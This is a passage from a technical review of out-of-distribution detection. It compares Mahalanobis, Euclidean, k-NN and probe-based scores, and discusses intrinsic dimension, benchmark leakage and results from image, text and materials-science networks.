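Suppose the ID data have a standard deviation of 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in 990 other, "thin" directions. The OOD data have the same spread, but their mean is shifted by 0.3, entirely within the thin directions. If the shift is the same in every thin coordinate, each moves by 0.0095, slightly less than its standard deviation.

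The squared Euclidean length of an ID point averages 10 + 990 × 0.0001 = 10.1, and nearly all of its variance of 20 comes from the wide directions. The offset raises the average for OOD points by 0.3² = 0.09. The difference between the squared lengths of a random OOD point and a random ID point has a standard deviation of √40 ≈ 6.3, so the AUROC is about Φ(0.09/6.3) = 0.506.

The offset is 0.3/0.01 = 30 standard deviations in the thin directions. For a shift of r = 30 in 1,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about Φ(900/(2√1,900)) = Φ(10.3), which is effectively 1.

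| Score | ID (mean ± s.d.) | OOD (mean ± s.d.) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean length | 10.1 ± 4.5 | 10.2 ± 4.5 | 0.51 |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 1,000 ± 45 | 1,900 ± 75 | ≈ 1 |

The two distributions hardly overlap at all, so the failure of Euclidean length is purely a weakness of the score.

Estimating the covariance would hurt detection only slightly here, because the shift is so large when measured in standard deviations. With 2,000 training points, the factor √(1 − d/n) reduces the shift from 10.3 to 7.3. Even with 1,100 points, the AUROC stays above 0.99. With only 500 points, the pseudo-inverse drops about half of the thin directions, but the other half still contain enough of the offset for almost perfect detection. The threshold still has to be set on held-out data because of the inflation that Maciejewski and colleagues measured.

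Discarding the thin directions hurts detection far more. The ten wide directions hold 99% of the variance, so a detector that keeps just enough principal components to reach 99% removes the whole offset, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

### Local intrinsic dimension

Strictly, the thin data vary in 1,000 directions, but they look ten-dimensional from a distance. Local intrinsic dimension makes this description more precise, and it can differ between parts of a dataset.

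Let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of a given point x. If the data near x fill an m-dimensional surface evenly, F(r) grows as rᵐ, so doubling the radius captures four times as many points on a plane and eight times as many in a solid. The local intrinsic dimension at x is the limit of

r·F′(r)/F(r)

as r goes to zero, which in this case equals m. Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, use this definition and note that the limit need not be a whole number for real data.

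The usual estimate of the dimension m uses only the distances from x to its nearest neighbours. If F grows as rᵐ, the logarithm of the ratio of the k-th neighbour's distance to a nearer neighbour's distance averages 1/m, so the estimate is 1 divided by the average of these logarithms. For example, if the five nearest neighbours are at distances of 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the four logarithms average 0.345 and the estimated dimension is 2.9.

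Another method adds noise to the data. Suppose the data lie on a plane in three-dimensional space. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ spreads them into a layer whose thickness is proportional to σ, so halving σ doubles the density at a point on the plane. In general, the log density changes by (m − d) for each unit of log σ when σ is small, and adding d to this slope gives the local dimension m. An earlier method, LIDL, measures the slope by training a separate normalizing flow at each noise level. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLIPD, which gets the slope from a single diffusion model, using the same gradient and curvature of the log density as SCOPED. On photographs, FLIPD's estimates depend on the type of network, but they consistently correlate with how poorly an image compresses. Kamkari and colleagues therefore recommend them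 as a measure of relative complexity.

With either method, the estimated dimension depends on the scale. In the thin-data example, the limit at r = 0 is 1,000. But among 50,000 training points, a typical point's nearest neighbour is about 1.3 away, and an estimate from neighbours at that distance is close to 10. With the noise method, the slope at a typical ID point gives a dimension of about 12 when σ is 0.3 and about 1,000 when σ is 0.001. The thin directions in this example contain everything that separates ID from OOD data, so such directions can be important even when the estimate is low.

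### Clusters of different dimension

Anderberg and colleagues use local dimension to correct a flaw in the local outlier factor. They start from a simplified version, SLOF, which divides a point's distance to its k-th neighbour by the same distance for each of its neighbours and averages the ratios. Such a ratio stands for a difference in density, but how large a difference depends on the dimension. A distance ratio of 1.2 means that the density differs by a factor of 1.44 in two dimensions and about 340 in 32. Their method, DAO, therefore raises each ratio to the power of the neighbour's local dimension:

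DAO(x) = (1/k) Σ_y ( d_k(x)/d_k(y) )^LID(y),

where y runs over the k nearest neighbours of x, d_k is the distance to the k-th neighbour, and LID(y) is the estimated local dimension at y. SLOF is the same formula with every exponent set to 1.

To test it, they generated datasets with two clusters of 800 points each in 32 ambient dimensions. Both clusters are standard Gaussians, but one varies in eight directions and the other in 2 to 32. They generated 30 datasets for each of 16 settings, 480 in all. In each cluster, they counted points beyond the 95% quantile of Mahalanobis distance from the centre as outliers.

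When both clusters were eight-dimensional, DAO, SLOF, LOF and k-NN distance did equally well. As the difference in dimension grew:

- DAO showed no apparent loss, provided that it estimated local dimension from neighbour distances in the way described above.
- LOF and SLOF got worse, LOF slightly more slowly.
- k-NN distance lost the most, with its AUROC falling behind DAO's by almost 0.01 for each unit of difference in dimension.

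On that trend, k-NN distance trails by a little over 0.2 when the second cluster is 32-dimensional. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. An ordinary point in the 32-dimensional cluster is about 5.9 units from its fifth-nearest neighbour, while an outlier in the eight-dimensional cluster is about 2.9 units from its own. The k-NN score therefore ranks nearly all of the 32-dimensional cluster as more outlying than the eight-dimensional cluster's outliers. Half of all outlier-inlier pairs contain one point from each cluster, and the score ranks nearly all of these correctly when the outlier is in the 32-dimensional cluster but almost none when it is in the eight-dimensional one. Its AUROC therefore can't be much above 0.75, however well it ranks points within each cluster.

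This experiment varies intrinsic dimension but keeps the ambient dimension at 32, so it can't show what happens when a dataset gains coordinates. The losses come from comparing distances across regions where they have different meanings. The losses follow the difference between the clusters, not high intrinsic dimension itself, since a second cluster with only two dimensions also creates a difference.

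The outliers in this experiment come from the same Gaussians as the inliers, so they are rare ID points. The experiment therefore measures how well a score finds regions of low density, which is not quite the same as OOD detection. A detector that knew each cluster's covariance matrix could reproduce the labels exactly.

The correction depends on how well local dimension is estimated. With an estimator that uses only the two nearest neighbours, DAO lost some accuracy, though less than LOF and SLOF did. With LIDL, DAO sometimes did worse than both. Anderberg and colleagues suspect that the neural networks in LIDL learn mainly from the inliers and estimate the dimension poorly around the outliers, where the estimate matters most.

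They also compared the methods on 393 real datasets, where DAO had the best average rank by a wide margin. Its lead tended to be larger when local dimension varied more within a dataset, but the correlations were weak, between 0.14 and 0.34. The comparison calls for some caution because a single repository supplied 350 of the datasets, and because every method used whichever neighbourhood size gave it the highest AUROC, a choice that requires labelled outliers.

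### A needle in a haystack

Thin data also appear in *phepy* (Tyree, Rupp and colleagues, 2025), a Python package for testing OOD detectors on examples small enough to plot. The paper introduced three tests. Two are in the plane, with training points along a line in one and around a distorted circle in the other. The third, the "needle in a haystack", uses data drawn from a ten-dimensional Gaussian, with one feature then set to a constant. An input is ID if it has this constant and OOD if it doesn't. The June 2026 revision of the paper (Krumbiegel, Tyree and colleagues, 2026) has a somewhat different set of detectors.

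In phepy's published code, all 10,000 training points have a fourth feature of −0.42. The 10,000 test points follow the same Gaussian as the training points in the other nine features, but their fourth feature is uniform between −0.92 and 0.08, except for about 1% of the points, which keep the value −0.42 and are therefore ID. An oracle only has to check whether the fourth feature equals −0.42.

The table gives the AUROCs from 2025 and the verdicts from 2026. A dash means that the revision does not discuss the detector's result.

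| Detector | AUROC (2025) | Verdict (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| One-class support vector machine | 0.479 | Fails completely |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.455 | Fails |
| Local outlier factor | 0.558 | Slightly better, but still fails |
| Gaussian process | 0.967 | Clearly better than the detectors above |
| Noise-contrastive Gaussian process | 0.470 | – |
| Reconstruction from principal components | 0.590 | – |
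| Auto-encoder, squared error | 0.503 | Poor |
| Auto-encoder, Mahalanobis distance of errors | 0.999 | Close to the ideal detector |
| Auto-associative Gaussian process | 0.914 | – |

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training data. A Gaussian process predicts a target variable, and the uncertainty of its prediction serves as the OOD score. An auto-encoder is a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. The auto-associative Gaussian process is also trained to reconstruct its input.

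With about 100 ID test points, the AUROC of a random score has a standard error of about 0.03. The three values below 0.5 are therefore consistent with chance, and the local outlier factor's 0.558 is only about two standard errors above 0.5. According to the *phepy* page on PyPI, the local outlier factor gives OOD inputs slightly lower confidence but doesn't clearly identify them.

Krumbiegel and colleagues say the Mahalanobis distance failed because it "does not perform well in higher dimensions". That explanation is hard to believe with ten features and 10,000 training points. Estimation error has almost no effect, because √(1 − d/n) is 0.9995, and the noise from nine ordinary features is tiny compared with a deviation in a feature that never varies in the training data.

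A more likely cause is the pseudo-inverse, which would ignore the constant feature. The other nine features have the same distribution in ID and OOD data, so the expected AUROC would be exactly 0.5, and the reported 0.455 is within two standard errors of that. The code for the haystack test generates the data but doesn't include the Mahalanobis detector, so the use of a pseudo-inverse is inferred from the result. The pseudo-inverse is a common choice, though, and another OOD library, detectors, uses it for its Mahalanobis score.

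If this explanation is right, adding 0.000001 to each variance would fix the detector. The constant feature would then have a standard deviation of 0.001, so a deviation of 0.1 would count as 100 standard deviations, and the AUROC should be about 0.998. With 999 varying features instead of nine and the same deviations, the AUROC should still be about 0.993, as long as the detector has enough training data to estimate the covariance well. But with the pseudo-inverse, the detector would fail even with two features, one varying and one constant.

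The two auto-encoder results fit this account. When the network reconstructs ID data, its errors in the constant feature are probably tiny but not exactly zero. The plain squared error sums the errors in all ten features, so errors in the nine varying features mask those in the constant one, much as Euclidean length missed the thin offset. The Mahalanobis distance of the errors rescales each by its usual size, which raises the AUROC from 0.503 to 0.999. The same distance therefore works in the same number of dimensions once the decisive feature has a small variance instead of none.

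Krumbiegel and colleagues find that a one-unit middle layer works best on this test, though wider ones are only marginally worse. They suggest that this may be because the ID data are "truly one-dimensional". According to the code, the ID data vary in nine dimensions, but the features share a strong common factor, which may be what a one-unit layer captures.

Tyree and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers to separate the ID data from artificial OOD points. In the haystack, the AUROC was 0.547 when the artificial points were scattered uniformly over the range of the inputs, and between 0.98 and 0.999 when they were pushed away from the ID data in the most revealing direction. Tyree and colleagues describe the higher scores as a best case, because the pushing used the errors of the ideal detector, which is built using knowledge of which feature is constant.

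The haystack test checks whether a detector can use a direction in which the training data never vary. Because d is 10 in every run, the test can't measure how detection changes with dimension.

### Separability belongs to a pair of distributions

Both the thin offset and the needle show that detection depends on where the OOD data lie relative to the ID data. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) make this point about classification in general in *Relative Intrinsic Dimensionality Is Intrinsic to Learning*, arguing that high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for two distributions to be separable, even when the data fill every dimension.

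In their example, the data are uniform in two balls of radius 1 whose centres are a distance ε apart. The best classifier uses a flat boundary halfway between the centres. If ε is 2 or more, the balls don't overlap and the classifier is always right, even in one dimension, so good separation doesn't require high dimension. High dimension doesn't guarantee it either, because in any fixed number of dimensions the accuracy approaches 50% as ε goes to zero. In 1,000 dimensions, a distance of 0.01 gives an accuracy of only about 56%.

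At a fixed distance of ε = 0.2, accuracy rises with dimension, from 55% in one dimension to 63% in ten, 84% in a hundred and 99.9% in a thousand. This happens because the standard deviation of a unit ball in any one direction is 1/√(d + 2), which shrinks as dimensions are added. Measured in standard deviations, the shift is therefore ε·√(d + 2), which grows from 0.35 to 6.3. A fair simulation would hold this measure of the shift fixed, and the accuracy would then hardly change with d.

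Sutton and colleagues then define an intrinsic dimension of their own, which is not the number of directions in which the data vary. Choose a centre c, draw a point y from a distribution D, and place a flat boundary through y at right angles to the line from c to y. Let p be the probability that a second point from D falls beyond this boundary. The intrinsic dimension n(D) is the number that satisfies

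p = 1/2^(n(D) + 1).

For a uniform ball centred at c, n(D) equals d. For the standard Gaussian it is lower, about 53 when d = 100, because the points vary more in length and a short y is easier to exceed. The relative intrinsic dimension n(D, D′) is defined the same way, except that the second point comes from another distribution, D′.

This quantity is not symmetric in the two distributions, and it also depends on c. For the two balls, when ε is at least 2 and c is at the centre of the first, the second has infinite dimension relative to the first, but the first has finite dimension relative to the second. Moving c to the centre of the second ball swaps these values, and placing it halfway between the centres makes them equal.

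Sutton and colleagues use these probabilities to bound the accuracy of a linear classifier that has seen k examples from a distribution Y and must distinguish Y from X. If p is the probability that a point from X falls beyond the boundary through a point from Y, the classifier labels a new point from X correctly with a probability between (1 − p)ᵏ and 1 − pᵏ. For n(Y, X) = 9 and five examples, that probability is at least 99.5%.

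But a high relative dimension alone does not make the distributions separable. Two identical balls in 100 dimensions have a relative dimension of 100, yet no classifier can tell them apart. If n(Y) is also 9, the bound for the other class implies that the same classifier recognises at most 0.5% of new points from Y, because it assigns almost everything to X. A useful classifier has to move its boundary back towards c until it accepts most of Y while still excluding X. The theorem covers such boundaries too, but a single relative dimension doesn't determine whether one exists. High dimension does guarantee here that individual points are easy to separate from one another, which is also why new ID data fall outside the convex hull of the training set.

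In another calculation, Sutton and colleagues increase the dimension by adding products of the original coordinates, up to a chosen degree. At degree three, ten coordinates become 286 features. The intrinsic dimension rises with the degree up to an optimal degree and then falls. Past that degree, points become harder to separate with flat boundaries even though the number of features keeps growing. The overlap between two distributions stays the same at any degree, because adding the products neither creates nor loses information.

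## Evidence from trained networks, and what reducing the dimension gains

The two-Gaussian model can be tested on the features of trained networks. If ID and OOD features differ only by a shift, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both (a probe) approaches the oracle, so we can estimate the size of the shift, r, from the probe's AUROC. The earlier formula then predicts the AUROC of a one-class Mahalanobis detector from r and the number of features, d. Comparing a probe with a detector on the same features also shows whether the detector fails because the features lack the necessary information or because the detector doesn't use it.

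### Probes and detectors on the same features

Balachandran made this comparison while auditing a detector that runs a trained transformer 26 times per input, once normally and 25 times with some of its attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions in the input) switched off. The detector reduces the results to 77 numbers, which measure how much the network's internal representation changes and how far it is from the ID class means. It then scores these numbers using a Mahalanobis distance fitted to ID data alone. The probe uses the same 77 numbers plus OOD labels.

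Across twelve settings with text, images and scanned documents, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.88 to almost 1 and the detector's from 0.60 to 0.98, with a median gap of about 0.11. The published gaps mentioned earlier are smaller because they are based on the best of three detectors, two of which work on the network's raw features instead of the 77 numbers.

The same paper also tests ordinary final-layer features from two image classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16. The table compares the measured AUROC of Mahalanobis distance with the Gaussian model's prediction. In the first row, for example, a probe AUROC of 0.994 implies a shift of r = 3.55, and with 77 features that gives a predicted AUROC of 0.75.

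| ID data | OOD data | Features | Linear probe | Mahalanobis, predicted | Mahalanobis, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Newsgroup posts | 77 | 0.994 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Scanned documents | Scientific documents | 77 | 0.959 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Newsgroup posts | Posts on Mac hardware | 77 | 0.882 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-100 | 2,048 | 0.942 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100 (ResNet-50) | CIFAR-10 | 2,048 | 0.953 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
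| CIFAR-10 (ViT-B/16) | CIFAR-100 | 768 | 0.971 | 0.55 | 0.97 |

The detector does better than predicted in every row, and in two of the image rows the prediction is far too low. An underestimated shift can't explain this. A shift alone would have to be about 11 standard deviations for Mahalanobis distance to reach 0.90 with 2,048 features, and a shift that large would make the probe practically perfect.

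More likely, the OOD features also have a larger spread. If their mean did not shift but their standard deviation were 3% larger in each of the 2,048 directions, Mahalanobis distance would have an AUROC of 0.91. A linear probe would do no better than chance, because a flat boundary cannot separate two Gaussians with the same mean. Small differences in spread add up over thousands of features, so simulations that only move the mean exaggerate how much performance real detectors lose.

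The number of features doesn't explain the differences between rows either. Both ResNet-50 rows have 2,048 features, but the detector reaches 0.90 in one and 0.59 in the other. Across the 24 standard pairs of image datasets the paper lists, the probe beats the better of Mahalanobis and k-NN distance on the same features by a median of only 0.02. However, the gap exceeds 0.1 for six pairs and reaches 0.32 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

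Adding features can even improve detection. The 77 numbers come in blocks, and Balachandran tested the Mahalanobis detector on successively larger sets of them. Going from the first 25 numbers to 50 raised its AUROC in all nine settings, for example from 0.658 to 0.840 on newsgroup posts. Going from 50 to 77 raised it in eight of the nine, so the added numbers evidently contributed more signal than noise.

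Balachandran explains the remaining gap with the proposition discussed earlier, that a one-class Mahalanobis detector responds only to the size of a shift. The probe also learns the direction and sign from labels. An older score, which condenses the network's response into a single number, had an AUROC of 0.19 on the newsgroup posts. Reversing the score would give 0.81, but nobody would know to reverse it without OOD examples.

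### Leakage and other explanations for the gap

A gap between probe and detector can also come from a mistake in the benchmark. In one test on scanned documents, the detector had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, while the probe separated them perfectly. But memos were a class in the network's training data and were also in the data used to fit the detector, so treating them as ID was correct. When Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the network, the detector's AUROC rose to 0.911 and the probe's fell slightly, to 0.985.

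A controlled experiment deliberately repeated the mistake in 20 settings with image classifiers. When the detector's fitting data included the "OOD" class, the better of the two detectors had an AUROC between 0.25 and 0.78. Removing that class from the fitting data, while keeping the same network and features, raised the range to 0.81–1.00. The dimension did not change, so a large gap is not evidence of a dimension effect until leakage has been ruled out.

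Balachandran proposes treating a probe AUROC of at least 0.95 combined with a best detector AUROC below 0.65 as a warning sign of such leaks. This rule flagged 18 of the 20 deliberate leaks and wrongly flagged one of the 32 clean settings. Among the 24 standard pairs, it flags only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 on ResNet-50, which has no leak. Leakage therefore doesn't seem to explain the gaps on the standard benchmarks.

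The probe may also rely on differences that a user doesn't care about. The image collection STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The probe still separates the two perfectly on both networks, while the best detectors reach only 0.80 and 0.77. Since the pictures mostly show the same kinds of object, the probe probably relies on how each collection was made, such as the original resolution of its images. STL-10 is still OOD by definition, but if the purpose is to catch unfamiliar objects, the detectors' lower scores are not much of a failure.

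An early version of the paper also claimed that the gap grows as OOD data get closer to ID data, with a correlation of −0.79. Balachandran retracted this claim because the measure of distance was a detector's AUROC, which was also used to calculate the gap. With an independent measure, the correlation shrank to −0.035.

### Materials, where most detectors are at chance

The largest test of probes against detectors is *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026), which uses graph neural networks to predict properties of crystals from their atoms and the bonds between them. It combines five properties, four network designs and 15 ways of dividing the crystals into ID and OOD groups. Each division separates a chemical or structural group, such as halides or cubic crystals, from the rest, and tests whether detectors recognise the smaller side as OOD. Dropping divisions with fewer than 50 OOD crystals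 leaves 264 settings. *MOOD* trains the networks with three random seeds.

All 15 unsupervised detectors had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Of these, cosine similarity to the closest training crystal had the highest mean, 0.531. The linear probe had a median of 0.500 and a mean of only 0.543, but it came close to 1.0 in some settings. The table gives mean AUROCs for each property.

| Predicted property | Linear probe | Cosine similarity | Average of 15 detectors |
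|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.569 | 0.522 |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.560 | 0.524 |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Formation energy | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.506 | 0.502 |

Yu and colleagues call the first two rows method bottlenecks, because the features contain information that the detectors do not use. They call the other three rows encoder bottlenecks, because the networks seem to have discarded the information. The "method bottleneck" label depends on comparing the probe with the average detector. The probe beats cosine similarity by only 0.03 or 0.04, which is below the paper's cut-off of 0.05.

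The gaps were much larger in some individual settings than on average. For refractive index and shear modulus, some probes scored between 0.7 and 1.0 where cosine similarity scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Most of the highest probe scores came from separating oxides or halides from other crystals.

Overfitting does not explain these results. The researchers tested each probe on crystals it had not been trained on, then repeated the procedure 100 times with shuffled ID and OOD labels. The real probe beat all 100 shuffled versions in 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus, with every seed. For each of the other properties, this happened at most once per seed, about as often as expected by chance.

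High dimension is unlikely to be a cause either, because the networks have only 64 to 256 features and cosine similarity had a mean AUROC of about 0.53 at every size. With 64 features and a probe AUROC of 0.99, the Gaussian model predicts an AUROC of 0.73 for Mahalanobis distance. Some of these detectors apparently do worse than the model predicts, whereas Balachandran's did better. Some OOD groups may be more compact than the ID data, which lowers any distance score. Yu and colleagues note, for example, that highly symmetric crystals lie near the centre of the training distribution.

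The near-chance probe results warrant more caution. The paper defines its "cubic" and "high space group" divisions the same way, as crystals with a space group number of 195 or more, so the two should give nearly identical results. They do for bulk modulus, but for shear modulus one network has an OOD error of 0.119 on the "cubic" division and 0.081 on the "high space group" division, a difference well beyond the variation between seeds. At least one of these divisions probably doesn't match its label.

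Prediction errors support the same conclusion. A network trained without halides to predict shear modulus had an error of 0.071 on ID crystals and 0.266 on halides. For bulk modulus, with the same network design, the errors were 0.060 and 0.059. Yu and colleagues argue that bulk modulus depends on coarse quantities, such as density and average bond stiffness, so the network can predict it without keeping chemical detail. That may be right, but mismatched labels would also make the two errors equal and put probes and detectors at chance. The near-perfect probes are better evidence, because mismatched labels are unlikely to produce an AUROC close to 1.

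### Predicting detection from the geometry of the features

If the number of features is a poor guide, perhaps some other property of the ID features predicts how well a detector will work. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for one in publicly available vision transformers, using ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. The models differ in size and training data, and include members of the BEiT v2, ViT, DeiT3, EVA02 and CLIP families.

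Their predictor is m·|s|, and lower values go with better detection. Here m is the local intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances to each point's 50 nearest neighbours and averaged over the data. The slope s describes how quickly variance falls from one direction to the next within classes. To calculate it, they sort the variances of the principal components from largest to smallest, plot their logarithms against rank and fit a straight line.

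The idea is that the two quantities can compensate for each other. Detection requires compact classes when there are few local directions, but the classes can be looser when there are many, because OOD data then have more ways to deviate. Janiak and colleagues write that the product "strongly predicts" the performance of Mahalanobis detectors across models, but they don't give the correlation in their discussion. The paper does report a median rank correlation of 0.54, but for how well a related formula tracks the variability of ID scores when the features of a single model are rescaled.

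The number of features may also affect the product directly. The large versions of these transformers typically have 1,024 features and the base versions 768. If the variances fall by the same total factor over 1,024 directions instead of 768, the slope is 25% smaller, so a large model gets a lower product even if its spectrum has the same shape. Large models may detect OOD data better for other reasons, which could explain part of the correlation.

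Minimising the product is also not a goal in itself. When the researchers rescale one model's features in different ways, their rule usually selects the version with the highest product. They acknowledge that a correlation across models need not determine the best setting within one model.

### Subspace nearest neighbours

The most direct attempt to improve detection by reducing dimension is subspace nearest neighbours, which Ghosal and colleagues introduced in 2023 alongside the theorem on k-NN density estimates. It changes how the network is trained, as follows:

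1. The network's score for a class is a sum of contributions, each equal to a feature's value times its weight for that class.
2. For each training image, the method ranks the features by contribution and keeps a fixed share of the largest.
3. It computes the class score from those features alone and trains the network with the usual classification loss. If four features contribute 3.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.4 and the method keeps half, the score is 4.5.
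4. After training, the detector rescales the feature vectors to length 1 and flags inputs with a large k-NN distance.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the average FPR95 was:

| Features used in training | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary k-NN) | 47.2% |
| Random subset | 42.2% |
| Most relevant subset | 31.3% |
| Least relevant subset | 64.0% |

Selecting the most relevant features improves detection by 15.9 percentage points, while selecting features at random improves it by 5.0. The random subset is the better test of what reducing the dimension achieves, because its features were not chosen for relevance. The other 10.9 points come from the choice of features, and choosing the least relevant ones makes detection much worse than using all of them.

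Even the 5.0-point improvement may not be an effect of dimension. In the Gaussian model, keeping a random quarter of the directions reduces r² to a quarter on average but only halves the noise. With a shift of 10 in 1,000 dimensions, the AUROC of the density score would fall from 0.93 to about 0.77, so keeping a random subset should make detection worse. The improvement more likely comes from the training, since training a network on a random part of its features resembles dropout, a standard method of preventing overfitting.

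Keeping 25% of the features worked best, and keeping only 5% made detection worse. A very small subset can exclude features in which OOD data differ. It can also leave the classifier too little information to classify well, which would change the features. The best percentage is therefore unlikely to be the same for other networks, and it doesn't measure the intrinsic dimension of the data.

### Principal components, residuals and normalisation

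Other methods leave the network unchanged and discard part of its features afterwards. What they discard determines which OOD data they miss. For example, suppose ID features have large variance in 10 directions and small variance in 90, and the detector knows the exact covariance. The table gives the AUROC for a shift of 4 standard deviations in either a large-variance or a small-variance direction.

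| Mahalanobis distance computed on | Shift in a large-variance direction | Shift in a small-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 directions | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| The ten main components | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The 90 residual directions | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Keeping only the main components helps a great deal if the shift lies among them, but is useless otherwise. Residual scores instead measure the part of a feature vector outside the main components, so they can detect inputs that break the usual relations between features. They miss inputs that shift along the main components, such as an object of a new class whose features are an unusual combination of familiar ones. The residual score also gains very little in this example because it still includes noise from 90 directions.

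Results on real features support both choices in different cases. Janiak and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance with growing numbers of principal components, adding them in order from either the largest or the smallest variance. Some models reached nearly their best FPR95 with a few large-variance directions, while others needed most of the spectrum. A ViT pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset did best using mainly the small-variance directions, which the usual reduction to principal components would remove.

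Shrinkage is a gentler way to reduce the influence of small-variance directions. Balachandran tried it on the 77 numbers in six settings, increasing the shrinkage until the distance became Euclidean. Shrinkage improved AUROC in four settings, for example from 0.868 to 0.908 on newsgroup posts, and reduced it in two, in one case from 0.838 to 0.808.

The paper explains this by arguing that Mahalanobis distance gives too much weight to directions with little signal. In four settings, the tenth of directions with the smallest variance held at most 0.5% of the squared shift between the means but 9% to 27% of the squared Mahalanobis distance between them. That weight is not necessarily too much, because every direction adds the same noise after rescaling. This tenth therefore adds about 10% of the noise and roughly that share of the signal or more. Another possible explanation is that the data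 do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

Normalisation divides each feature vector by its length. This keeps the vector's direction and removes only one dimension, so it can do little about noise from thousands of irrelevant features. It does remove variation in length, which can distort the fitted covariance matrix, but the detector then misses OOD inputs that differ from ID inputs only in length. For example, if an ID vector has a length of 30 and a blurred image produces a vector with the same direction but a length of 10, the two vectors are identical after normalisation.

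Janiak and colleagues also test a partial version. They divide each vector by its length raised to a power β, so a length L becomes L^(1−β). Setting β = 0 changes nothing, β = 1 makes every length 1, and β = 0.5 turns a length of 100 into 10. They choose β for each model from ID data alone, using the product m·|s|. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets, first for 12 transformers and then for two of them.

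| Score | Average of 12 models | ViT-L | CLIP (ImageNet-12k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-NN distance | 40.1% | 34.3% | 32.5% |
| ViM | 38.2% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.2% | 25.3% | 33.5% |
| Mahalanobis, length 1 | 36.0% | 28.2% | 27.8% |
| Mahalanobis, chosen β | 35.3% | 25.3% | 26.4% |

ViM combines a residual score with the network's class outputs. On average it does slightly worse than plain Mahalanobis distance, which keeps all directions. Normalising the features to length 1 improves the Mahalanobis score for ten of the 12 models and worsens it for two, including ViT-L. The choice of model matters far more than any of these adjustments, since the FPR95 of plain Mahalanobis distance ranges from 25.3% to 45.7% across models.

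Removing dimensions did not help the materials networks much either. Yu and colleagues used only the residual part of ViM, because their networks have no class outputs, and treated the components covering 95% of the variance as the main ones. This score had a mean AUROC of 0.509. Reconstruction from 50 kernel principal components, which can follow curved structure in the data, reached 0.512.

Knowing which components to keep can produce larger gains. Li and colleagues got a gain by keeping the best components for each OOD dataset, but choosing them required OOD data, so a detector built from ID data alone cannot count on the same gain.

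### The objection that detectors answer the wrong question

In the same 2025 paper, Li and colleagues argue that refining these scores cannot solve the underlying problem. A distance score measures whether an input's features are unusual, but the task is to decide where the input came from. These can differ, as with the airplane that a network takes for a cat. They argue that this mismatch remains even with larger models, combined feature and output scores, or training on sample outliers.

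Balachandran accepts the objection but adds that benchmark errors can make detectors look worse than they are, as with the memos. Such errors explain only part of the gap, because the probe still beat the Mahalanobis detector by 0.07 on the same 77 numbers after the correction. No change of protocol would remove that difference.

Asking whether an input's features are unusual may still be useful, even if it is the wrong question, because unusual features are evidence that the input is OOD. The strength of this evidence depends on the network. Janiak and colleagues found that the same Mahalanobis score misses far fewer OOD images with some transformers than with others. However, even with the best of the 12 models, the score accepts a quarter of the OOD images, so unusual features are still a weak proxy when missing an OOD input has serious consequences.

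A third reply is that the origin of an input may not be what matters. Someone screening materials mainly wants to know which predictions are wrong, and a crystal from a new group does no harm if the network predicts its properties well. In 153 of Yu and colleagues' settings, the network's error was higher on OOD crystals than on ID ones. Across these settings, the AUROC of cosine similarity rose by about 0.18 for each doubling of the ratio of the two errors, and the ratio accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC.

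They also tested how much error a user would avoid by rejecting the crystals with the most OOD-like scores. On a scale from 0 for random rejection to 1 for rejecting the worst predictions first, eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. The scores therefore contain some information about errors even when they barely separate ID from OOD data, but they leave most bad predictions unflagged.

This reply applies to the materials networks because every crystal has a true refractive index or shear modulus, whichever group it belongs to. It does not apply to the classifier of cats and dogs, because neither label is correct for an airplane.
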